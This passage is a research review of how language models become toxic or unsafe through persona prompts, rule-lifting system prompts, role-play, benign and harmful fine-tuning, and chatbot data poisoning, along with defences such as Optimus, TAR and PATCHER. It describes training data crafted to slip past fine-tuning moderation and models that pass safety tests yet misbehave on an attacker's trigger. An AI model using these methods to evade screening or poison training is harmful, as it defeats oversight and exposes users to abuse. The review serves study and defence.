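Much of the effect came from the model refusing less often. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 answered hostile requests 13% of the time, and with even an entirely normal persona it answered nearly three times as often. Toxicity also depended on the request. Dictator personas were almost four times as toxic as the model without a persona when the user asked for a remark, but their toxicity score was only 0.16 on the unfinished sentences, which did not ask for hostility, though some were already hostile. Only the openly bad characters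 were very toxic on both tasks. Taking the highest of five scores also makes every persona look more toxic than a user would find it in a single reply.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, gave the models permission to be rude instead of assigning them a persona. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sentence openings from the same collection. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-3.5 continued non-toxic openings with toxic text in 1.2% of cases, and GPT-4 in 0.3%. When both the system prompt and the user's message lifted the content rules and encouraged rudeness, the rates rose to 99% and 100%. For three versions of GPT-3, an older model without this safety training, the rates on the same openings were 26% to 31%. The two newer models had been trained to follow instructions, and this made them more toxic than GPT-3 when they were told to be rude.

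The 99% is the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. A 17% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. The actual share of toxic continuations was probably well above 17%, since GPT-4's highest toxicity score per opening averaged 0.91.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared 33 system prompts, this time with one reply to each of 1,200 toxic openings. The prompts were of four types: direct instructions, role-play, disguising the request as another task, and asking for the answer as a computer program. Direct instructions produced the most toxicity on average. The most effective prompt was a role-play, but it also contained direct instructions. Wang and colleagues suggested that long and intricate role-play was harder for the models to follow. GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5, probably because it followed instructions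 more closely.

The three most effective prompts all explicitly asked for swear words. Perspective gives swearing high toxicity scores, so the ranking partly reflects how much profanity each prompt produced. A prompt that produced polite contempt for a minority could have scored lower while doing more harm.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, scored the toxicity of GPT-4's answers to 52,002 everyday requests, and only 13 scored above 0.5. Average scores were low even in creative writing, the most toxic category, at 0.036 compared with 0.018 for programming. The researchers then wrote 20 requests for insults, framed as writing exercises. GPT-4 answered all of them, with an average score of 0.478, while GPT-3.5 refused some and averaged 0.334. GPT-4 did refuse when asked to aim the insult at an identifiable group, such as gay people.

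Zhang and colleagues also translated the insult requests into 17 other languages. German answers averaged 0.602 and Portuguese ones 0.526, compared with 0.406 in English. The gap nearly disappeared when they translated the answers back into English before scoring them. German then scored 0.395, Portuguese 0.382 and English, after the same treatment, 0.387. Perspective may score German and Portuguese more harshly, or the translation may have softened the insults, so the higher scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 was ruder in those languages.

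Some older attacks had stopped working by then. One hid a hateful request inside a programming exercise, but GPT-4 pieced the request together and declined it. A newer jailbreak from a public website still made GPT-4 swear at users who had asked harmless questions.

Personas had much less effect than in the work of Deshpande and colleagues. Giving GPT-4 the role of a fictional character known for foul language raised its average score on the insult requests only from 0.543 to 0.581, and randomly chosen roles lowered it to 0.387. The two results can be reconciled because GPT-4 already answered the insult requests without a persona, so there was no refusal to remove. Deshpande and colleagues mostly used requests that GPT-3.5 would otherwise have declined. The GPT-4 test was also small, with five roles of each kind.

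### Imitating real users and playing assigned roles

A prompt can also base a persona on a real person's writing. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) had six models stand in for 1,186 people who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election on X, answering the same posts. One version of the prompt gave only the person's political leaning, and the other gave their username, profile and 30 of their past posts.

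About 5% of the people's own replies were toxic, at a Perspective threshold of 0.6. Models given only a person's political leaning produced few toxic replies. Toxicity rose when the prompt included the person's past posts, and Google's two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small open-weight Gemma 3, were then toxic more often than the people they imitated.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. A perfect imitation would rank above the person's median post half the time and above all 30 posts about one time in 31. Nearly all the models' replies ranked above the median more than half the time, and those from Google's models clustered at the very top. This ranking could mislead, because people may be angrier in an argument than in their other posts. The 5% baseline avoids this problem because it comes from replies to the same posts.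 The models that exceeded it were Google's.

The models exaggerated other things as well. DeepSeek's imitations used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the real users did. This suggests that the models exaggerated whatever was most distinctive about a person, which for some people was hostility. The study covered only single replies about American politics.

Assigning a language model a role can also make it hostile, even without any hostile examples. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had models play a prison guard and a prisoner, as students did in the much-criticised Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard's personality was abusive, respectful or unspecified, and the prisoner's was rebellious, peaceful or unspecified. Five open-weight models held 2,000 conversations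 of 19 messages each, and a toxicity classifier scored every message.

Abusive talk often appeared even when the prompts gave neither character a personality. Compared with a guard who had no assigned personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points and a respectful guard lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points. When the prisoner was peaceful, the share of toxic messages from the guard rose by 7 points, perhaps because submission invited more abuse. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference.

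The prison setting may have influenced the results. The models' training data very probably included accounts of the original experiment, and some of the prompts mentioned it or warned of abusive language. Those additions made little difference, but the word "guard" may be enough to suggest cruelty. A test with shop assistants and customers might have produced different results.

The conversations seldom escalated. Toxicity usually stayed level or peaked early and then fell. Campedelli and colleagues also tested whether the hostility of one character's message helped predict the hostility of the other's next message. In every scenario, it did so in at most a quarter of the conversations, but such a test can easily miss a real effect when each side speaks only nine or ten times.

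### What makes a persona hold or lapse

A persona prompt fails if the model refuses to play the persona. Even small models now normally refuse direct requests for abuse. In *TriEval* (2026), a small test of bias, toxicity and truthfulness, four models from different companies refused every request to write a demeaning message. Assigning a persona avoids some refusals, but how many depends heavily on the model.

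Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PersonaHate* while generating training data for hate speech classifiers. They gave eight models, mostly from 2024, a fictional frame and one of 2,285 personas, and asked for the character's opinion of each of 34 groups. The models refused less often than when asked directly, but GPT-4o-mini still refused 30% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80% and Claude 3 Haiku 88%. Half of the requests were for favourable opinions, which are less objectionable, so the refusal rates for hostile opinions were probably higher.

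Most of the answers were not hateful. Six automatic judges rated each answer, and at least four of them classified it as hate speech in 13.9% of cases. Multiplying each model's answer rate by its share of hateful answers shows that about 0.5% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku produced hate speech, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If every answer had counted as a successful attack, the rates would have been 12%, 71% and 99%.

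The persona's source mattered as well. Some of the personas were descriptions that GPT-4o had inferred from hateful posts on 4chan, and these led to hate speech in 21.3% of answers, compared with 6.8% for general-purpose personas. (The paper gives both figures as results for GPT-4o-mini, which is impossible if that model's overall rate was 3.6%, as it also reports. They are much closer to the average for all eight models.)

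A model that accepts a hostile role may still play it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from fiction, from moral paragons to villains. Another model scored each performance, starting at 5 and deducting points for inconsistencies with the character's description. The average fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, and most of the drop came between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones. Letting models reason before they answered did not help. Skill at playing villains also had little to do with general ability. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a popular chatbot ranking but came 16th of 18 at playing villains.

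The models had the most trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and they often substituted open aggression, so a low score here does not mean that the model was polite. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a meeting between two scheming rulers into a shouting match full of insults and threats. Yi and colleagues base their evidence for this substitution on reading examples, not on a count. They suspect that safety training discourages deception more than ordinary rudeness. If they are right, it is easier to prompt a model into crude abuse than into patient, skilled bullying.

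Examples can strengthen or weaken a hostile persona, depending on what they contain. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 25 personalities, ranging from cooperative to manipulative, and sent them about 380 harmful requests. They counted unsafe answers of all kinds, not only toxic ones. With only a description of about 50 words, the models gave unsafe answers 17% to 32% of the time. The researchers then added five short dialogues in which the character discussed harmless topics.

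| Model | Description only | With harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% |

In Llama and Gemma, the examples removed most of the danger that the description had added. Harmless examples without any persona also made Llama slightly safer than it was with no prompt at all, so part of the benefit came from showing good behaviour. Nudo and colleagues saw the reverse when their examples included a user's angry posts. Both results fit the idea that a model infers from its context who is speaking, and that samples of someone's speech are stronger evidence than a description. The examples barely affected the Qwen models, the newest of the four, and Li and colleagues' results do not show why.

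A weak model may fail to stay in its assigned role during a conversation. In the prison study, human annotators rejected any conversation in which a character spoke out of turn or took over the other's part. They rejected 90.5% of Mistral's conversations and 73% of Mixtral's, but only 1.5% of Command-r's. Campedelli and colleagues excluded Mistral and Mixtral from their analysis, so their findings on abuse come from the three models that could stay in role.

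Newer models rarely get confused in this way, but they can still abandon a role or take it too far. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) told three models to play a menacing game character and gave them two rules that can conflict: stay in character, and respect any signal from the player that the scene has become too much. Each model had 240 conversations of eight turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of them, most often when the player stepped outside the story. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B instead carried on past the player's safety signal in 58% and 62% of conversations. A developer who wants a convincing villain may therefore prefer the models that are less likely to stop when the player signals.

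These rates come from a stress test in which the researchers had GPT-5-mini act as the players and design situations that would strain a particular rule, so real players would probably see fewer failures. The test was also strict, counting a single lapse in eight turns as a failure. GPT-5-mini judged the answers too, and it agreed with human annotators (76%) about as often as they agreed with each other (77%).

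*@GrokSet* (2026), which collected public exchanges between users and the chatbot Grok on X, found that Grok mostly did not become toxic when users abused it directly. It did when users asked it to play a character, or when it copied a hostile user's tone. The prison conversations showed little of this mirroring, but both speakers in them were models with fixed roles. Nobody controlled what Grok's users wrote, so the records cannot separate the effect of a user's tone from that of the subject or the earlier thread.

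Little research has tested how well models maintain a persona over a long conversation. Ghate and colleagues tested five roles and found that the first violation came, on average, between the second and fifth turns. A short test therefore catches many failures, but would miss a slow drift over hundreds of messages. They limited their conversations to eight turns because longer ones would have needed too much computing power.

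## Experiments that used fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model more toxic even when nobody has put anything abusive in the training data.

### Harmless training data

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested 28 small open-weight models from the Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Phi (Microsoft) families. They compared base models with versions the makers had trained to follow instructions. They then gave each instruction-trained model a short round of LoRA training on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content.

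Every model continued the same 2,400 openings. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 were severely toxic openings from the same collection, and 400 were about race, gender, age or religion. A hate speech classifier labelled the continuations.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
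| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' training reduced toxicity in all four models that have a public base version, but fine-tuning on Dolly reversed most or all of the reduction in three of them. The toxic text came mostly after hostile openings. After fine-tuning on Dolly, for example, Gemma-2B continued 14.6% of the severely toxic openings with toxic text, but only 3.7% of the random ones. An ordinary user would therefore see less toxicity than the totals suggest. However, the classifier is designed to detect abuse aimed at groups, so it probably missed some purely personal insults.

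To judge which differences were real, Hawkins and colleagues compared the classifier's raw scores, which run from 0 to 1. They assumed that each model's scores follow a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, and estimated a range of plausible values for the difference between two models' means. They called a difference credible if the range excluded zero. By this test, instruction training made all four models less toxic, and Dolly made five of the six more toxic, with Llama-2 the exception. They preferred this method to a standard significance test because, with thousands of outputs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. But if most outputs score near 0 and a few toxic ones score near 1, the toxic outputs have little effect on a mean estimated with a heavy-tailed curve. The percentages in the table are a better guide to the size of the change.

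Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. If a model forgets its safety training, its toxicity should return towards the base model's rate. If it picks up patterns from the new data, all models trained on Dolly should end up at a similar rate. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B finished just below their base rates, which fits the first explanation, but Gemma-2B finished nearly four percentage points above its own. The six models started with rates between 0.6% and 6.3% and finished between 5.8% and 8.8%. This narrowing looks more like the influence of the data, but six small models are too few to decide between the explanations.

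The same team also tested 12 popular variants that other people had made from these models and shared on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open-weight models. Eight were more toxic than the model they came from, but a variant's stated purpose was a poor predictor of how much its toxicity changed. Toxicity rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in an "uncensored" Llama-2, but only from 0.6% to 0.8% in a Gemma-2-2B whose maker had set out to remove its refusals. This may be partly because the models were tested on continuing sentences, which gave them little to refuse. On the severely toxic openings, Llama-3.1 scored 7.2%, its Chinese-language variant 10.2% and its German-language variant 5.7%. None of the 12 variants came with a published safety evaluation.

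### Refusing less is not the same as insulting more

A year earlier, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had found related accidental damage from training on harmless instructions. They sent models 330 harmful requests of types that Meta's and OpenAI's usage rules prohibited, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After training on the Dolly instruction set, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on Alpaca, another harmless instruction set, led to higher final rates of 31.8% and 16.1%.

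These figures measure willingness to help with something harmful, which can change without any change in toxic language. In this experiment, Llama-2 became about 20 times as likely to give a seriously harmful answer after fine-tuning on Dolly, whereas Hawkins and colleagues saw no credible change in its toxicity. The two teams trained the model differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the areas where safety suffered most.

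Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured both compliance with unsafe requests and the toxicity of answers in the same models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and on Alpaca, and both models then fulfilled more unsafe requests. They scored toxicity on the answers to requests for hate speech, excluding refusals. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average and more variable, but Llama's average changed much less. Llama answered more requests, but some of its answers were essentially harmless.

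They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, so most of the harm came from the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers and not from the training process itself. In the most extreme case, training runs that differed only in their random seed gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, so a small difference between two single runs means little.

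Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, general instruction data weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases, while maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42. All three were versions of the same model trained on maths.

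Cao and colleagues also tested whether these models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe on each original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 models. At the last position before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models that had become more compliant (a rank correlation of −0.87 between compliance and the remaining separation). The activations still contain the information that a request is harmful, but it no longer leads as reliably to a refusal. The probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

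### Partly toxic training data

Cheruvu and colleagues mixed toxic conversations into friendly ones while developing Optimus, a defence first released in 2025 as TuneShield. One mixture contained 30% offensive examples, such as insults, threats and hate speech. The other contained 10% "specialised" examples, which are often recognisable as harmful only in context. In these, the reply agrees with a toxic remark, expresses a stereotype, or ignores signs that the user is in distress. The researchers used a lower percentage of specialised examples because they had fewer of them.

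They trained three chatbots on each mixture and measured the response toxicity rate for toxic inputs.

| Chatbot | Offensive: clean data | Offensive: 30% toxic | Specialised: clean data | Specialised: 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (400 million parameters) | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| BART (140 million) | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat (7 billion) | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

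When the input was harmless, the rate of toxic replies was close to zero. The friendly conversations in the training data contained little hostility, so the models had probably learned to give toxic replies mainly to hostile or troubled remarks. Someone who only made small talk with one of these bots would probably not notice that it was toxic.

Llama-2-Chat was the only one of the three models with modern safety training, yet it became the most toxic after fine-tuning on the offensive mixture. It was also by far the largest, so it may have learned the data better. BlenderBot, which Meta had trained to be empathetic, was the least toxic after fine-tuning on the offensive mixture, but not on the specialised one.

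The true rates are uncertain. The classifier had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 59.9% on offensive language, and correcting for both would raise Llama-2's rate from 50.8% to about 77%. But the same correction gives an impossible 115% for BART on the specialised mixture. The classifier's error rates must have been different on the chatbots' replies than on its own test data, so the 77% is doubtful too.

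### How Optimus repairs the data and the model

Optimus is for developers who want to train a chatbot on conversations they cannot fully trust. It starts by sorting the examples with a toxicity classifier. The researchers' own classifier, which relies on an aligned model's judgement, had an average F1 score of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective.

If the developer only deletes the flagged examples, the chatbot still learns to be toxic from those the classifier misses. Optimus therefore keeps the opening of each flagged conversation and replaces the toxic reply with a synthetic one, which the researchers call healing data. The replacement is either a fixed polite sentence or a kind, relevant answer that an aligned model writes for that conversation. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.

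The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies to the same conversation. Here the better reply h is the healing reply and the worse reply t is the original toxic one. For each conversation x, training adjusts the model π to maximise

log σ( β [ log π(h | x)/π₀(h | x) − log π(t | x)/π₀(t | x) ] )

where π₀ is the model before this step, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. The expression grows as the healing reply becomes more probable than it was and the toxic reply less probable. Learning from this contrast also reduces toxicity of kinds that the classifier often missed.

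The table shows the response toxicity rate of Llama-2-Chat at each stage, with the researchers' classifier and replies written for each conversation.

| Training | Offensive | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic mixture, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replies replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

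For BlenderBot and BART, replacing the replies was enough to bring toxicity below the clean-data rate, often to zero.

Conversation quality suffered only slightly. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real human replies better. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 4.27 with clean data to 6.22 with the full defence on the offensive mixture, and from 5.46 to 6.11 on the specialised one. An automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well a reply fits the conversation rose a little, from 0.606 to 0.624 on the offensive mixture and from 0.596 to 0.604 on the specialised one. The defence roughly doubled training time in the one case for which the researchers report it.

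A weak classifier still limits the result. When OpenAI's moderation service replaced the researchers' classifier, 15.4% of Llama-2's replies on the offensive test remained toxic, more than with clean data. In another test, the researchers made their classifier miss 85% of one type of specialised example. Toxicity stayed near the clean-data rate when the missed type was biased opinions (13.6%) or ignored distress (9.8%). It reached 46% when the missed type was agreement with toxic remarks, the most common type. When an attacker who knew the defence corrupted the healing replies, Optimus reduced toxicity from 50% to 17%.

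### Training on harmful material alone

GPT-4chan, the best-known model trained on a hostile forum, was a public release and not a controlled experiment. The closest experimental evidence comes from models trained entirely on harmful requests and answers that comply with them.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the rate of seriously harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. With ten examples, the rates rose to 88.8% and 50%. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the fine-tuned models also agreed to write hate speech.

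Larger and newer models are no safer. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most damaging version of each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and models averaged 0.81 after LoRA training on harmful data. In a smaller follow-up, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

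These experiments don't directly show how reliably a model trained only on abuse would insult people. Its training data would contain no civil replies, so it would probably be toxic more often than the chatbots of Cheruvu and colleagues, and also in response to harmless remarks.

The loss of ability depends on how strongly the training optimises for harm. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 90% condition and maximised harm, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model still complies with every request but may be too impaired to give useful help with a crime. An abusive bot needs much less ability, because even a crude insult can hurt.

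Training on partly toxic data did little damage of this sort. The offensive mixture raised Llama-2's perplexity from 4.27 to 5.31 and left its fit with the conversation unchanged at 0.606. But Cheruvu and colleagues measured quality on harmless inputs, to which the model still replied politely, so the coherence of the abusive replies is unknown. They may be less coherent, since GPT-4o often became incoherent in the research on emergent misalignment after training on faulty answers written by people.

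### What fine-tuning services screen for

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect the training data, test the finished model and monitor its use. In 2023, OpenAI's check on training data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. When they ran the harmful answers through public tools, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21%, Perspective 17% and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, 27%. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples.

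Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples without any toxic or sensitive words. The examples passed every check, including GPT-4's, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on them gave seriously harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds that a fine-tuned model can also pass its safety tests and misbehave only when a user supplies a trigger that the attacker knows.

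In its documentation for the Azure cloud service, Microsoft describes checks before and after training. A fine-tuning job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity, and the sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence. Microsoft then tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also tests all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*.

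Stricter checks also block legitimate work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reported that the company had rejected a training file although its public moderation tool flagged almost nothing in it. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a model for planning data analysis failed safety tests after training on data that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had since changed the system to prevent this. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the checks make mistakes.

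OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and models already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own computer faces no screening.

### Training that is harder to undo

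For open-weight models, any protection has to be built into the weights before release. Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods for doing this, and most had little effect. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 for harmfulness across the malicious attacks. Of the methods that did not badly damage the model, TAR did best, lowering the average to 0.79, but it had no effect on two other models. The version of TAR that its inventors had released lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

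Some defences worked better against a much weaker attack, which used brief training with only 2% harmful examples. After careful adjustment, a method called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama base model still scored 0.41. Such defences could help a developer whose data accidentally contains a little abuse.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports more progress with a method called PATCHER. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and records δ, the total change in its weights. The developer then trains the original model to minimise

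α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L measures its error on safe answers, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The model thus learns weights that give safe answers both as they are and after the simulated attack. Some earlier methods computed a new attack for every update, which made long attacks too expensive to simulate. PATCHER uses the same δ for many updates.

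In the main test, attackers retrained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one of three harmful data sets. The attack success rate on a standard list of harmful requests was 56% with ordinary safety training and 18% with PATCHER for one data set, 70% and 37% for another, and 76% and 71% for the third. The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from the data set on which PATCHER did best.

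Removing some of a model's weights before fine-tuning may make it less likely to become harmful by accident. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared ordinary models with ones pruned in this way before training on Dolly. After training, the pruned version was 88% less harmful for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 32% less harmful for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

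Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of pre-training, so that safety does not depend on refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models that had never seen certain information related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning aimed at restoring it. Filtering will probably work less well for toxic language, because insults use ordinary words and a few thousand examples can teach the style, whereas dangerous biology depends on specialised knowledge that an attacker must supply again. A model that has seen no abuse may also be worse at recognising it, which would be a drawback for a chatbot that must respond sensibly to hostile users.

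## Studies that compared fine-tuning with prompting

Few researchers have built both fine-tuned and prompted abusive bots and tested them in the same experiment. The earliest comparison, by Weeks and colleagues in 2023, was part of a study of whether outsiders could make a polite chatbot abusive just by talking to it. Later studies compared the two methods for harassing a simulated victim, writing hateful text to train moderation tools, and imitating real people on social media.

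### Learning from user conversations

In dialog-based learning, the developer periodically fine-tunes a chatbot on its recent conversations with users. The bot learns to copy the users' messages, since copying its own would reinforce its mistakes. This is much cheaper than collecting new conversations, but it lets any user add to the training data. Microsoft's Tay also learned from users, but the company revealed little about how the training went wrong, so Weeks and colleagues set up an experiment to measure how much abuse a bot learns this way.

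The researchers attacked two small chatbots. One was DD-BART, which they made by fine-tuning the small language model BART on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The other was the 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, Facebook's empathetic chatbot. Experiments with human users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other copies of BlenderBot took the place of ordinary users. Each attacked chatbot took part in 24,000 conversations of ten turns.

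In 1% to 40% of the conversations, a malicious bot posed as a user and was abusive in every one of its turns. The researchers then retrained each victim chatbot on a random half of the examples from these conversations and tested it with 1,000 friendly inputs and 1,000 toxic ones. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

The abuse came from one of three sources:

- **Random posts.** The attacker inserted abusive tweets from a collection of 1,351, whatever the conversation was about.
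- **A fine-tuned bot.** The researchers trained a BART model on 249,000 Reddit exchanges that their toxicity classifier had scored above 99%.
- **A prompted bot.** They gave GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, a written instruction and one example of a rude exchange.

The fine-tuned bot took more work than Weeks and colleagues had expected. Even after training on nothing but highly toxic comments, it gave toxic replies to friendly messages only about 40% of the time. They blamed BART's original training, which had used mostly clean text. If their classifier missed as many toxic replies as it did on its own test data, the true rate was nearer 58%, still far from reliable. To make the bot toxic more consistently, they generated several replies to each message and had the classifier pick the most toxic. The prompted bot needed no training, and they found it surprisingly easy to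 build, though they added a similar filter to it.

### What the victims learned

The table shows the victims' response toxicity rates after malicious bots had poisoned 30% of the conversations.

| Victim and type of input | No attack | Random posts | Prompted GPT-J | Fine-tuned BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, friendly | 0% | 1.52% | 1.96% | 21.98% |
| BlenderBot, friendly | 0.04% | 0.56% | 1.92% | 7.60% |
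| DD-BART, toxic | 0.64% | 38.16% | 31.34% | 60.52% |
| BlenderBot, toxic | 0.58% | 36.94% | 43.22% | 40.06% |

With friendly inputs, the fine-tuned bot was clearly the most effective at teaching other chatbots to be abusive. It made DD-BART toxic 11 times as often as the prompted bot did, and BlenderBot four times as often. Against DD-BART, the prompted bot was only slightly more effective than random tweets.

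The ranking was different for toxic inputs. The prompted bot was less effective than random posts against DD-BART when 5% or more of the conversations were poisoned. It was the most effective source against BlenderBot at every poisoning rate, though its lead at 1% was negligible. When 10% of the conversations were poisoned, BlenderBot answered 31.8% of toxic inputs with abuse if it had learned from the prompted bot, compared with about 24% to 25% for the other two sources.

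Weeks and colleagues concluded that attackers do better with a toxic chatbot than with random tweets, because one of the two bots produced the highest rate in 11 of their 12 main comparisons. The prompted bot, GPT-J, beat the random tweets in only eight. They suggested that victims learn abuse more easily when it fits the conversation. But GPT-J was much larger than BART and could read the victim's last message, so its replies should have fitted the conversation far better than random tweets did. It still produced a lower rate than the tweets when DD-BART faced toxic inputs. They did not measure how well the injected abuse fitted the conversation, so their explanation is untested.

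The amount of poisoning mattered most for friendly inputs. With 1% of conversations poisoned, both victim chatbots answered at most 0.2% of friendly inputs with abuse, but between 4.6% and 13.8% of toxic ones. Poisoning 1% was therefore enough to make a chatbot toxic only to people already hostile to it, although Cheruvu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later cited this work as showing that 1% is enough. The fine-tuned bot had to poison 40% of the conversations to make DD-BART abusive to more than a third of friendly users. On a busy service that would require many fake accounts, and Weeks and colleagues did not model accounts or the checks that might catch them.

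The way the poisoned conversations developed may partly explain the difference. After the first insult, the recent context already contained abuse, so the victim was trained on more examples of abuse following abuse than of abuse following a friendly remark. Cheruvu and colleagues' later chatbots fit this explanation, since they learned their abuse from collections of hostile exchanges and were almost never rude to friendly users.

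BlenderBot resisted toxicity better than DD-BART when the inputs were friendly, and Weeks and colleagues suspected that its training in empathy had helped. If so, the protection was limited, because BlenderBot became highly toxic when Cheruvu and colleagues trained it on replies that agreed with toxic remarks or ignored a user's distress.

### Why this does not settle which method is better

The prompted malicious bot, GPT-J, had about 40 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned one, BART, and was trained on different text. Weeks and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-J or prompt BART, so their comparison does not show how much of the gap came from fine-tuning itself.

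Toxicity can vary greatly between models even when the method stays the same. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to copy the tone of hostile input, with the probability of a toxic reply sometimes above 98%. The instruction-trained versions of the same models were much less toxic, in some cases by more than 30%. GPT-J is also a base model, so its abuse may have been milder because the last message it read before each reply came from the victim and was usually polite.

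The fine-tuned bot also had some advantages unrelated to its method. It and DD-BART were both based on BART, and a model may learn more easily from text generated by a closely related model. Against BlenderBot, which is not based on BART, its lead was smaller for friendly inputs and disappeared for toxic ones. The toxic test inputs also came from the same Reddit collection as the fine-tuned bot's training data.

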